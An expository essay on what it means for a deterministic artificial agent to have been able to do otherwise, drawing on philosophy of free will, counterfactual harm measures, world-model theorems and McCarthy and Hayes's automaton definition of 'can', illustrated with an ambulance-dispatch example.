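# Alternative possibilities and "could have done otherwise" in an artificial agent's moral deliberation

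## What does it mean to say that an agent could have done otherwise?

An agent could have done otherwise if a different action was possible for it at the time. People who deliberate assume that they have more than one option, and people who regret a choice, or blame someone for one, assume that a different choice was possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) starts from these assumptions. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether they are true of human beings. They seem even harder to defend for a computer program, which does the same thing every time it runs on the same input from the same state.

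### The dispatch example

For example, a program that dispatches ambulances might have one free vehicle and two emergency calls, A and B, only one of which the vehicle can answer. Sending it to A saves one person for certain. Sending it to B saves two people if the road is clear and nobody if the road is blocked, and the probability of a clear road is 0.6. The expected number of lives saved, which is the sum of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, is 1.0 for A and 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 for B. The program picks the larger number and sends the ambulance to B. If the road turns out to be blocked and the person at A dies, a relative might complain that the program could have sent the ambulance to A.

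Sending the ambulance to A was one of the program's options. An *option* is an action that an agent treats as available when it deliberates, which for this program means an action that it scores and compares. An agent may be unable to carry out one of its options. If the dispatch radio had failed a minute earlier, the program would still have had both options, but it could not have sent the ambulance to either address.

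A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. "If the ambulance had gone to A, one person would have lived" is a true counterfactual. So is "if the program had put the chance of a clear road at 0.4, it would have sent the ambulance to A", since B would then have scored only 0.8. Neither settles the relative's complaint, because the first describes the result of a different action but not how the program would have come to take it, and the second describes the program's response to a different input.

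The difficulty is that the program is *deterministic*, meaning that its complete present state and its inputs fix everything it does next. The state includes the code, the contents of memory and, if the program uses a pseudo-random number generator, the seed from which the generator starts. If we restore that state and enter the same two calls and the same 0.6, the ambulance goes to B again.

### Four senses of "could"

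What an agent can do depends on which facts one holds fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) illustrates this with a man called Keyne, who hands his wallet to a mugger demanding his money or his life. Keyne had control of his arm and knew how to refuse, so in one sense he could have refused. But if one also holds fixed that he was rational and valued his life far above his money, it is natural to say that the threat left him no choice. Philosophers have no agreed rule for choosing which facts to hold fixed. Garrett (2026) points out in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"* that an action can be consistent with the facts and still be something the agent can't do. Speaking Finnish does not contradict never having learnt it, yet a person who never learnt Finnish can't speak it.

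The loosest sense that matters here is general ability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet still has the general ability to serve, because that ability depends on her training and not on her present surroundings. The dispatch program has something comparable, since its code can assign an ambulance to either call and would assign it to A on a night when the figures favoured A. Kittle, in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, warns that "general" is used both for an ability that survives the loss of any opportunity to use it and for one that works across a wide range of circumstances. A program written for one small town would keep its ability while the town's only ambulance was in the garage, but that ability would work in few circumstances.

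The tennis player has ability with opportunity when she is at the service line with a ball and a racquet, because nothing prevents her from serving. In this sense, the dispatch program could have sent the ambulance to A only if the vehicle was free, the radio worked and the route to A was open that night. In the example, all three conditions were met.

Someone could still object that a program has no abilities of either kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on abilities reserves the word for powers that relate an agent to an action, so a glass that would break if struck has only a disposition. It is disputed whether the dispatch program counts as an agent. Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, ties agency to having a body that one controls and denies that a computer has one.

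A far stricter standard counts an action as possible only if it could follow from the complete actual past under the actual laws of nature. List (2023), in *Agential possibilities*, draws the histories of a deterministic universe as lines that never branch, so nobody in it ever has more than one possible future. For the dispatch program, the fixed facts include its code, the two calls and the figure of 0.6, so only B is possible. In a deterministic world, the same standard would rule out every action an agent didn't take, however skilled the agent and however good the opportunity.

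People also say that something could happen, such as rain tomorrow, when they mean only that, for all they know, it will. This is epistemic possibility, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* defines by what may be true given constraints such as what we know. Whether the program could have sent the ambulance to A in this sense depends on whose knowledge we consider and at what time. An engineer who has read the code and seen the figures can rule A out before the program runs. When the program has computed 1.0 for A but nothing yet for B, it has stored no result that rules A out. But its code and data already imply that it will pick B, so if an agent knows whatever follows from its information, A was never possible for the program in this sense either.

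Being unsure what one will do is different from being able to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on alternative possibilities illustrates this with two smokers. Fred feels that he can resist a cigarette, but his craving is too strong, so he has no alternative to smoking. His sister Fanny feels too weak to resist and smokes, but she did have an alternative, since with a little effort she would have resisted.

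### Determinism, compatibilism and incompatibilism

Determinism, as a thesis about the whole world, is the claim that the way things are at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens afterward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* uses a similar definition and distinguishes determinism from predictability and fatalism, which people often confuse with it. A chaotic system can be deterministic even though no predictor with finite powers could predict it, and parts of an indeterministic world could be easy to predict. Fatalism is the belief that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. In the dispatch example, the ambulance goes to B because of the program's comparison, and a different comparison would have sent it elsewhere, so its destination is not fated.

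A deterministic system can operate in a world that is not deterministic. Whether a fallen tree blocks the road to B may be pure chance, but the program's response to any given report about the road is fixed. In the human case, nobody knows whether determinism is true of the world, and those who think that blame requires alternatives can reply to the worry about physics that people ordinarily assume determinism is false. People cannot make the same assumption about the dispatch program, because its designers built it to be deterministic.

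*Compatibilism* is the view that free will or responsibility can exist in a deterministic world, and *incompatibilism* is the denial of that view. A compatibilist need not believe that determinism is true, only that its truth would not by itself rule these things out. Writers differ on whether the two terms concern free will or responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incompatibilism reserves them for claims about free will and notes that many recent writers use them for claims about responsibility. The difference matters because a person could hold that determinism rules out free will but not responsibility.

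According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), some compatibilists hold that people in a deterministic world would still be free to do otherwise, while others hold that responsibility does not require this freedom. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) argues that we should ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view an AI system as an agent that chooses between alternatives, and that its algorithms need not be indeterministic.

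### Deliberation, obligation and blame

The relevant sense of "could" depends on what the alternatives are for. To deliberate, an agent needs options to compare, but it only has to treat them as available. In an example from John Locke, people carry a sleeping man into a room with someone he longs to see and lock him in. He wakes, is delighted with the company and stays. He can weigh staying against leaving and decide to stay, although he could not have left.

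Alternatives also limit obligation. *Ought implies can*, which philosophers often associate with Immanuel Kant, is the claim that an agent is obligated to do only what it is able to do. The meaning of "can" is contested here too, and *Some Contemporary Issues about Ought Implies Can* mentions physical, psychological and general ability among the candidates.

In *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, Vranas (2007) defends a precise version of the principle that "ought" implies "can", on which an agent who has an obligation to do something at a given time has both the ability and the opportunity to do it at that time. Ability consists of the necessary skills, physical capacities and knowledge. An agent can have the ability even if she is unlikely to succeed or believes that she lacks it. For example, a chess player may be able to beat an opponent who usually beats her. Opportunity is a situation that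 lets her use the ability, such as a scheduled game. On this principle, an obligation ends when the ability or the opportunity to fulfil it does. If a traveller needs a noon flight to keep an evening appointment, she can still keep it that morning, but once she misses the flight she no longer can, and her obligation ends.

Vranas means objective obligations, which depend on the agent's actual situation and not on what the agent has reason to believe about it. It follows, odd as it sounds, that if the road to B in the dispatch example was blocked, the program had no obligation to save the two people there, because it had no opportunity to do so. Any obligation it had was to the person at A, supposing that the program, or the ambulance service that runs it, has obligations at all. The figure of 0.6 doesn't change this, though it may matter a great deal for blame.

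The *principle of alternative possibilities* is the claim that an agent is morally responsible for what it did only if it could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969) named the principle in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, noted that its exact meaning was controversial, and argued that it is false. The principle is still intuitively appealing. If Kurt steals John's lunch, people blame Kurt, but they stop when they learn that somebody had brainwashed him into it. The usual explanation, as Steward notes, is that it would be unfair to blame someone for what she could not have avoided.

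The principle states only a necessary condition. Kurt also has an excuse if he reasonably mistook John's lunch for his own. An ambulance service that relied on a well-founded estimate of the road has the same sort of excuse, even if it could have sent the vehicle to A in every sense of "could". Defenders of the principle usually add a historical clause. Tom, who turns violent when drunk, may be unable to keep from throwing a punch, but he is still to blame if he could have declined the drink.

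"Ought implies can" supports an argument that blame requires the ability to do otherwise. If Kristin is to blame for robbing a bank, then she ought not to have robbed it. If she ought not to have robbed it, she could have refrained. So if she is to blame, she could have refrained. This falls short of the full principle because it doesn't extend to praise. A person who does something praiseworthy has done what she ought to do, so "ought implies can" doesn't show that she could have done anything else. The argument also uses "could" in the same sense throughout. Anyone who accepts "ought implies can" only for ability with opportunity, as Vranas does, can conclude only that blame requires ability with opportunity. They need a further argument to show that blame requires an action to be possible given the complete past and the laws of nature.

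The philosopher David Widerker argues for alternatives with a question that a blamed person may ask, which is what they should have done instead. When Trent coughs loudly during a lecture because a bug has flown into his mouth, and the lecturer glares at him, he can ask her this and she has no good answer. The relative of the person at A can answer that the program should have sent the ambulance to A. Whether that answer is fair depends on whether a rule that always picks the larger number removes the program's ability to send the ambulance to A, or only explains why the program did not use that ability.

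## Why would a moral agent need to represent actions it does not take?

The relative who complains that the program should have sent the ambulance to A is comparing what the program did with something it did not do. Many moral judgements involve such a comparison, but an agent that made only judgements that don't might not need to represent alternatives.

### Comparisons and prohibitions

Calling an action "best" or "least harmful" compares it with the alternatives. If sending the ambulance to B is expected to save 1.2 lives, nobody can tell from that number alone whether it is the best choice. A surgeon who calls an amputation necessary is also claiming that no drug or smaller operation would have saved the patient. An agent fails to help someone only if it could have done something that would have helped.

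An agent can follow a flat prohibition without comparing actions. If an ambulance service forbids its vehicles to cross a closed level crossing, its routing program can check a planned route against the rule without knowing of any other route. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) note in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* that people sometimes judge an act by whether it causes harm and sometimes by whether it breaks a rule. They also found that adults and children facing a new kind of situation adopt the rules that would have better consequences if everyone followed them. People have to compare imagined worlds to arrive at such a rule, even though they can then apply it without comparing anything.

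Prohibitions also leave many choices undecided. Neither of the dispatch program's options breaks the rule about level crossings, so the program needs another way to choose between them.

### Adding an option

A comparative verdict on an act can change when the list of options changes, even if the act stays the same. Suppose a town on the far side of B has a spare ambulance that is too far from A to help there but has an even chance of reaching B in time. The program could now send its only ambulance to A and ask the other town to cover B, saving an expected 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.0 lives. Sending its ambulance to B without asking for help would still save an expected 1.2. If the program ought to do what is best, this second act was permissible before but no longer is.

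Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a self-driving car that detects a stationary car eight seconds before it would hit it. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so the software does not alert the driver, Bob. It steers into the safety fence and injures him, though less badly than the collision would have. If the car's only options were to steer into the fence or do nothing, it chose the less harmful one. But Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. If he is right, and alerting him counts as an option, the car could have done better for him. Beckers and colleagues do not say who is right. They trace the disagreement to which options are considered, and a designer has to list those before the car leaves the factory.

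### The argument from moral advice

Removing an option can matter just as much. In an example from *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (van Inwagen, 2025), Henry has promised to feed van Inwagen's cat but is invited to spend the week with the President at Camp David. An adviser rightly tells him to stay and feed the cat. In a second version, a neurosurgeon called Nellie wants Henry to go and will alter his brain if he decides to stay. Henry decides to go on his own, so Nellie does nothing. Van Inwagen thinks that Henry is unable to stay in this version, and that "you should stay" is therefore the wrong advice. It doesn't follow that "you should go" is the right advice, since perhaps neither is.

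Van Inwagen argues that moral advice presupposes ability. If someone deciding between X and Y ought to do X, then "you ought to do X" is the right answer when they ask which they ought to do. But that answer is right only if they are able to do X. So anyone who ought to do X is able to do it, which is a version of "ought implies can". To support the premise about ability, van Inwagen imagines a man with a couple of hundred dollars who asks where to take a friend to dinner tonight. It would be absurd to recommend a restaurant in Paris while admitting that he can't get there. Van Inwagen uses the same reasoning to argue that nothing is anyone's fault unless they were at some point able to act otherwise.

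If determinism means that agents can do only what they actually do, this argument implies that nobody ever ought to have done anything else. Ma, in *Culpability Without Ability*, objects that the argument requires the ability too early, since the agent needs it only after receiving advice. Advice is a cause, and an adviser can hope that it will help bring about the act. The condition is that if someone had advised the agent to do X, and the agent had then tried, it would have done X. This can be true in a deterministic world because it concerns a slightly different past that includes the advice. Ma adds that the world must be stable enough that small changes in the timing or wording of the advice would not change the result. The dispatch program meets a similar condition, because it would have sent the ambulance to A if an operator had given it a low enough probability that the road was clear.

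Ma's weaker condition gives the same results as van Inwagen's in van Inwagen's own examples. The man could not reach Paris tonight however hard he tried, and Nellie would have stopped Henry from staying. The two conditions differ only if determinism by itself makes people unable to do otherwise, and the restaurant example can't show whether it does, because money and distance keep the man from Paris. A drawback of Ma's proposal is that it treats advice mainly as an attempt to influence what someone does, while a person who asks what she ought to do usually wants to know what is right. Ma accepts that the proposal fits badly with the view that moral advice reports moral truths.

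There is also evidence that ordinary people do not share van Inwagen's premise. *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* reports experiments in which participants said that people had moral obligations whether or not they could fulfil them, although ability made a large difference to blame. The participants may have been using "ought" in the sense that the philosopher C. D. Broad called comparative, which only measures something against a standard, as in "this soup ought to have less salt". The results count against the premise as a description of how people talk, but they do not show that telling someone to do the impossible is good advice.

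### Harm compared with what would have happened

On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an act harms a person if she would have been better off had the agent not done it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula that an algorithm can use. Their baseline is a *default action*, such as giving a placebo or following standard clinical practice. Let U(a, y) be how well off the person is when the agent does a and the outcome is y. If the default action d would have led to the outcome y*, the harm is

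max{0, U(d, y*) − U(a, y)}

Nobody can be certain what the default would have led to, so the formula averages this quantity over the possible outcomes y*, weighted by their probabilities given what actually happened. The benefit is the same quantity with the two utilities swapped.

Suppose that a disease kills half of the people who get no treatment. A cautious treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A drastic treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so an algorithm that considers only survival scores them equally. With no treatment as the default, the cautious treatment harms nobody. The drastic treatment kills some patients who would have recovered without it, and its expected harm is half of 20%, or 0.1.

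Richens and colleagues prove that an act's expected benefit minus its expected harm always equals its expected utility minus that of the default. In the example, this is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for the cautious one and 0.4 − 0.1 for the drastic one), so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. To make the agent prefer the cautious treatment, they subtract the harm, multiplied by a number λ, from the utility.

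We can apply the same calculation to the dispatch example, using the number of lives saved as utility. If the default is to send the ambulance to A, sending it to B has an expected harm of 0.4 × (1 − 0) = 0.4. With the penalty, B scores 1.2 − 0.4λ and A scores 1.0, so the program chooses A whenever λ is more than 0.5. But if the default is to leave the ambulance in the garage, nobody would have lived, so the harm is zero and the program chooses B whatever λ is.

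Penalising risk has different effects from penalising harm. In another example, an AI assistant manages an investment for Alice. It can multiply her stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to her return for certain, or cancel the investment. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the stake by 20, which also multiplies any losses. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the $10 trade, and if the penalty is large enough it shrinks or cancels her investment, because its objective does not distinguish the losses it causes from those the market would have caused anyway. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers her expected return.

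Richens and colleagues prove that simpler adjustments, such as giving a lower score to deaths that follow the drastic treatment, cannot provide the same protection in every environment. They call an objective *factual* if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome that actually occurs. They call an action *strictly harmful* if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. The theorem applies when the agent has the default action and at least two others, and when no action is so good or bad in itself that the person would prefer or reject it whatever the outcome. Under these conditions, for every factual objective there is some change in how outcomes depend on actions after which a strictly harmful policy maximises that objective, even if the agent is retrained. Maximising utility minus the penalty for harm never favours a strictly harmful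 action.

The theorem guarantees that a dangerous change exists, but not that it is likely. It also measures harm relative to a default action, a baseline that critics reject. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows clinical guidelines in prescribing a drug, and a patient who then has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives zero harm, although the drug clearly harmed the patient.

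Beckers and colleagues instead use a *default utility*, a level of well-being that need not result from any particular action. On their definition, an act harms someone if it leaves them below that level and causes them to be worse off than they would have been under an alternative act. This separates harming people from merely failing to benefit them. If Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, he does not harm Robin, who had no reason to expect them. But if Robin is his caddy and has received new clubs every season, Batman does harm him. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default utility, and they consider this flexibility an advantage. Richens and colleagues reply that this definition sometimes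 classifies harmless actions as harmful, and that it is too hard to compute except in simple causal models.

Harm can also be defined without a default. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares any two actions directly and counts an individual as harmed if the action that is better on average turns out worse for that individual. However, Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that comparing treatments in pairs can rank them in a cycle. In their invented example, one sixth of untreated tuberculosis patients die and the rest keep a latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half of the patients, with side effects, and leave half with a highly resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cure one sixth without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant infection. At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment,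 and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, but at least two thirds do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics.

Sawant and Stensrud conclude that doctors should compare the expected utilities of treatments and stop asking what would have happened to each patient. They point out that no trial can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so trial data usually give only upper and lower limits on counterfactual harm. But the circle in their example appears because the baseline changes from one comparison to the next, and because the rule counts patients without considering how much each gains or loses. A fixed default action, with harms weighted by utility, gives each treatment a single number, so the treatments can be ranked without a circle. Their remedy would also rate the cautious and drastic treatments as equally good, unless the utilities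 distinguished deaths caused by the disease from deaths caused by the doctor. Anyone who thinks that difference matters has to choose a baseline and defend it.

### What capable agents must know

Being good at reaching its goals may also require an agent to represent actions it does not take. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The term "world model" is ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. Here it means an estimate of how likely each next state is, given any state and any action, including actions the agent never chooses.

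The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can observe it fully and get from any state to any other. The agent follows a deterministic rule that chooses an action based on the goal and everything that has happened so far. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between such sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent must be competent, meaning that its chance of reaching each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

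The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and watching which alternative it pursues. If a competent robot goes looking for the engineer, that is evidence that the repair was less likely to succeed. By varying the goals, an observer can estimate the probability of every transition from the agent's choices alone. If the true probability is P, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

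With P = 0.6 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.23 for goals of up to 11 steps and about 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore have more accurate information about its environment. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with a low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

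The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues construct an agent of this kind that always acts optimally but whose choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partially observable environments and to less general agents. The theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour contains information about the probabilities, and an agent could have this information without using it to plan. The information is also not enough to calculate counterfactual harm. A doctor could learn from it that half of untreated patients survive, but not whether a particular patient who died after treatment would have survived without it.

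### Acting well without comparing

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from perceiving and reacting without an internal representation of the world. The dispatch example gives his view some support. When one person is waiting at A and two at B, B scores higher exactly when the chance of a clear road is above 0.5, so a program with the single rule "go to B if the chance is above 0.5, otherwise go to A" would always make the same choice as the original without calculating the value of either trip. For a larger town, designers could store the right destination for every combination of calls in a table for the program to look up. The computer scientist John McCarthy contrasted this method with searching through possible actions. Trained habits can work the same way. For a narrow job, a rule or table may be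 better because it is quick and easy to check.

The rule works because its designers compared the options in advance. If the neighbouring town offers its spare ambulance, the rule will keep sending the only local vehicle to B until somebody rewrites it, whereas the original program would only need to be given one more option to score. The theorem about world models also applies to tables, so a table that produced competent behaviour for a wide range of multi-step goals would have to contain enough information to reconstruct the probabilities, even though the program that consulted it never compared two actions. Brooks's view is therefore defensible as a claim about what happens at the moment of action, but much less plausible as a claim about what a versatile agent needs to have learned.

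### Which options an agent considers

An agent that compares its options can't compare everything it might do. In a scenario from Phillips (2017), Josh's car breaks down on the way to the airport. He could hail a taxi, bang on the car to try to fix it, sneak onto public transport, or trade the car for a ride, but he could not teleport. Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, used scenarios like this to study which actions people treat as possible before they have time to think.

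Participants judged whether each of 144 events was possible. The events were ordinary, improbable, physically impossible, immoral or irrational. Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, while the others had time to reflect. Phillips reports in TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* that hurried participants called the immoral and irrational actions impossible almost 40% of the time, while those who reflected rarely did. The Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) gives higher figures for immoral actions, up to half under time pressure and a quarter after reflection. In both accounts, time pressure made people much more likely to call a wrong act impossible. Watkins and Brandt replicated the effect in *The moral landscape of war* (2019) and found that it varied with how immoral the act was, though setting the stories in a war did not change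 it as they expected.

Hurried participants may not have meant "impossible" literally. *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* raises a similar doubt about young children, who often say that improbable events can't happen but report trouble picturing only the truly impossible ones. Adults with a second and a half to answer may be confusing "possible" with "acceptable". A later study, *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, found that hurried adults also distinguish less between different moral judgements. Participants judged actions from a set of 240, answering questions such as whether an action was morally acceptable or should be done. For immoral actions, the average correlation between answers to different questions was 0.83 under time pressure and 0.23 after reflection. Hurried participants were also more likely to say that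 improbable and irrational actions were not permissible.

Quick judgements about what is possible seem to matter. Phillips found that participants' judgements of whether someone had been forced to act depended on what people treat as possible by default, rather than on what they accept as possible after reflection.

Cushman suggested to the Harvard Gazette that it may be easier to do the right thing if wrong acts seem impossible, because admitting that they are possible could make them tempting. Ignoring them also saves time, since stealing or hijacking is rarely a good way to catch a flight. But if Josh were driving a dying passenger to hospital, taking a stranger's car without permission might be right. He would never compare that option with the alternatives if he had already dismissed it as impossible.

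## How can a deterministic program work out what it could do?

A program can't compare its options until it has a list of them. The designers of the dispatch program wrote that list, with one option for each call. A program meant for unfamiliar situations would have to work out for itself what it can do, and it would have nothing to compare if the answer were always the one action its code is going to produce. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that an intelligent program must be able to show that it has alternatives "without denying that it is a deterministic machine", and they proposed a definition of "can" for this purpose.

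### Cutting the output lines

McCarthy and Hayes model the world as a group of connected automata. An *automaton* is a simple machine that has a state and exchanges signals with other automata. Time moves in whole steps. An automaton's state and incoming signals at one step determine its state at the next, and its state determines the signals it sends, so the whole system is deterministic.

To find out what one automaton can do, we cut the lines that carry its signals to the others and feed in signals of our own. Let p be the automaton, s the starting situation and π a condition such as "the box is under the bananas". Then

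can(p, π, s) is true if some sequence of signals on p's cut lines would eventually produce a state in which π holds.

This does not depend on the signals that p would actually have sent. An *intervention* means setting a variable in a model to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it.

McCarthy and Hayes illustrate the definition with three automata that all start in state 0. Automaton 1 adds 1 to its state at every step. It sends automaton 2 the signal 2 while its own state is 0, and the signal 1 after that. Automaton 3 sends automaton 2 the signal 0 while its own state is 0, and it never leaves that state. The state of automaton 2 changes by the rule

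a₂(t + 1) = a₂(t) + s₁(t) + 2s₃(t)

where a₂(t) is its state at time t, and s₁ and s₃ are the signals from automata 1 and 3. The table gives the state of automaton 2 in the original system and in two systems with a cut line.

| | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No line cut | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Automaton 1's line cut, signals 1, 1, 1 fed in | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Automaton 3's line cut, signals 1, 0, 0 fed in | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

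In the original system, automaton 1 sends a 2 at time 0, and automaton 2 jumps straight to state 2. Its state never decreases, so it is never in state 1. A signal of 1 at time 0 would have put it there. Automaton 1 therefore can put automaton 2 in state 1 "but won't", as McCarthy (2000) added when he restated the example in *Free Will – Even for Robots*. Automaton 3 can't put automaton 2 in state 1, because signals are never negative and the 2 from automaton 1 arrives whatever automaton 3 sends. It could make automaton 2 skip states 2 and 3, as the last row shows, but it won't.

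We can cut the dispatch program's line to the ambulance's radio and send the message "go to A" ourselves. The ambulance goes to A and the person there lives, so the program could have saved that person, although its code was always going to send the ambulance to B. If the radio had been broken, no message would have moved the ambulance, so the program could not have saved them. At least in this case, the definition gives the same answers as ability with opportunity, even though the program is fully deterministic.

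McCarthy and Hayes use the same cut to define causes. An automaton causes a condition if changing its signals would have prevented the condition. By this definition, automaton 3 is a cause of automaton 2 entering state 3, even though it only ever sends zeros. The definition also covers omissions, such as a dispatcher's failure to answer a call.

The cut also gives a program a way to learn from its mistakes. It can test the claim "If I had struck this match yesterday, it would have lit" in a model where someone cuts the nerves and feeds in the signals for striking the match. In that model the claim is definitely true or false, depending on whether the match was wet, among other things. In his letter *Free will and determinism*, McCarthy (1984) accepted that a robot might need to know what it could have done in order to do better next time. But he thought that this mattered less than knowing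 what it can do now, and that philosophers emphasise "could have" because they are interested in praise and blame.

### Signals from outside

An agent usually can't control everything that affects the result, so McCarthy and Hayes offer two definitions of what it "can" achieve. Under the stricter one, an agent can achieve a goal only if one fixed sequence of outputs would achieve it whatever signals arrive from outside. Under the looser one, the outputs may depend on the signals the agent receives, so the agent can achieve the goal if some automaton in its place would.

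Suppose a sensor shows, before the ambulance leaves, whether the road to B is clear, and the goal is to save as many people as the road allows. No fixed message guarantees this, because the right destination is B if the road is clear and A if it is blocked. But a program that read the sensor and chose accordingly would always succeed, so the dispatch program can achieve the goal in the looser sense, even if its code has no instruction for reading the sensor.

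An agent's abilities then depend on its position, not on anything inside it. A brick wired to the radio in place of the program could save the person at A, because the right signal on its line would have that effect. McCarthy and Hayes admit that this is counter-intuitive. They respond by treating the agent as several automata and cutting the lines inside it.

### Where to make the cut

If we draw the boundary between a person and the world at his joints, we can sensibly ask whether he can fit through a hole. But we also have to say that he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we instead draw the boundary at the nerves that lead to his muscles, the limits of the muscles count and he can no longer make the jump. He can still ride a unicycle, even if he has never tried, since the right nerve signals would keep him upright.

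To account for what a person knows, McCarthy and Hayes imagine an "organ of will" that makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain. If this organ is treated as separate from the rest of the brain, someone who doesn't know the President's secret telephone number can't dial it, because the part of his brain that carries out his decisions doesn't contain it. He can still dial those digits if someone reads them to him. McCarthy later added that the organ probably doesn't correspond to a specific part of the brain.

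The dispatch program has similar layers. Suppose a man has collapsed at home and nobody has called for help. If we cut the line to the radio and feed in our own messages, the program can save him, because one of the possible messages contains his address. If we cut at the step where the program picks from its scored list, the only signals available are "A" and "B", so it can't save him. The outer cut includes actions that the program had no way of finding, so the inner cut is the one that matches its options.

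If we kept moving the cut further in, the agent would eventually be able to do only what it actually does, and the word "can" would be superfluous. McCarthy and Hayes conclude that there is no single best notion of "can" and that people use different ones for different purposes. McCarthy wrote in his 1984 letter that the original paper had invited "carping" by not making this clear enough. The exact position of the cut hardly matters for the relative's complaint, because the ambulance goes to A whether we feed "A" into the radio, feed "A" into the selection step, or feed a probability of 0.4 into the calculation.

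The position of the cut matters more for compulsions. Fred, the smoker whose craving is too strong for him, decides whether to light a cigarette. If the craving blocks his decisions after he makes them, a cut at the organ of will leaves the craving in place, so by the definition he can't refrain. If the craving shapes the decision itself, the same cut removes its influence, so he can. Most people would say he can't refrain in either case. The definition therefore handles broken radios and weak muscles better than defects in the part of an agent that makes decisions.

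What an automaton can do may also depend on how the world is divided into automata. McCarthy and Hayes imagine two Martians watching a meeting. One sees several people, while the other groups all the heads into one automaton and all the bodies into another, so they may disagree about what each automaton can do. The first Martian can point out that each head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads, and will still do so after the meeting.

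McCarthy and Hayes support this with a counting argument. We can split any automaton in two by writing its states into the cells of a grid, so that the row gives the state of one part and the column the state of the other. But in most cases the two parts would have to exchange many different signals. Automata that split into parts exchanging only a few signals are rare, so an automaton with one such split is very unlikely to have a second. McCarthy and Hayes infer that the usual division of the world into people and things is almost certainly unique and objective.

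This argument assumes that the world resembles an automaton picked at random, which it may not. It also helps little when parts constantly exchange signals. For example, if a second program estimates the state of the road and exchanges data with the dispatch program every second, it is unclear whether we should treat them as one agent or two.

### Simple deterministic free will

An agent can have several options without choosing between them. McCarthy distinguishes the set of results an agent can achieve from the agent's knowledge of that set. A typical chess program can achieve many results, but it scores its moves one at a time and cannot consider the whole set. A human player notices when a position is "cramped", meaning that few moves avoid disaster, and tries to put the opponent in such a position.

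In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy (2002) describes the minimum he thinks a system needs in order to choose. He uses the situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions that he and Hayes presented in 1969. A *situation* is the complete state of the world at an instant, and Result(e, s) is the situation that follows if event e occurs in situation s. Many events may be possible in s, and the theory of Result does not specify which of them will occur, so it describes a branching future.

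A second expression, which McCarthy took from *Actions and Other Events in Situation Calculus*, removes the branching. Occurs(e, s) means that event e does occur in s:

Occurs(e, s) → Next(s) = Result(e, s)

For an actor with two possible actions, a₁ and a₂, two formulas then describe a choice:

Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a₁, a₂, s)), s)

Choose(actor, a₁, a₂, s) = if Prefers(actor, Result(a₁, s), Result(a₂, s)) then a₁ else a₂

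Under the first formula, the actor does whatever Choose returns. Under the second, Choose returns a₁ if the actor prefers its result, and a₂ otherwise. McCarthy's example is greedy John, who prefers any situation in which he is richer. One action would leave him with $2 million and the other with $1 million, so we can deduce that he takes the first. The deduction depends on the results of both actions, including the one he doesn't take.

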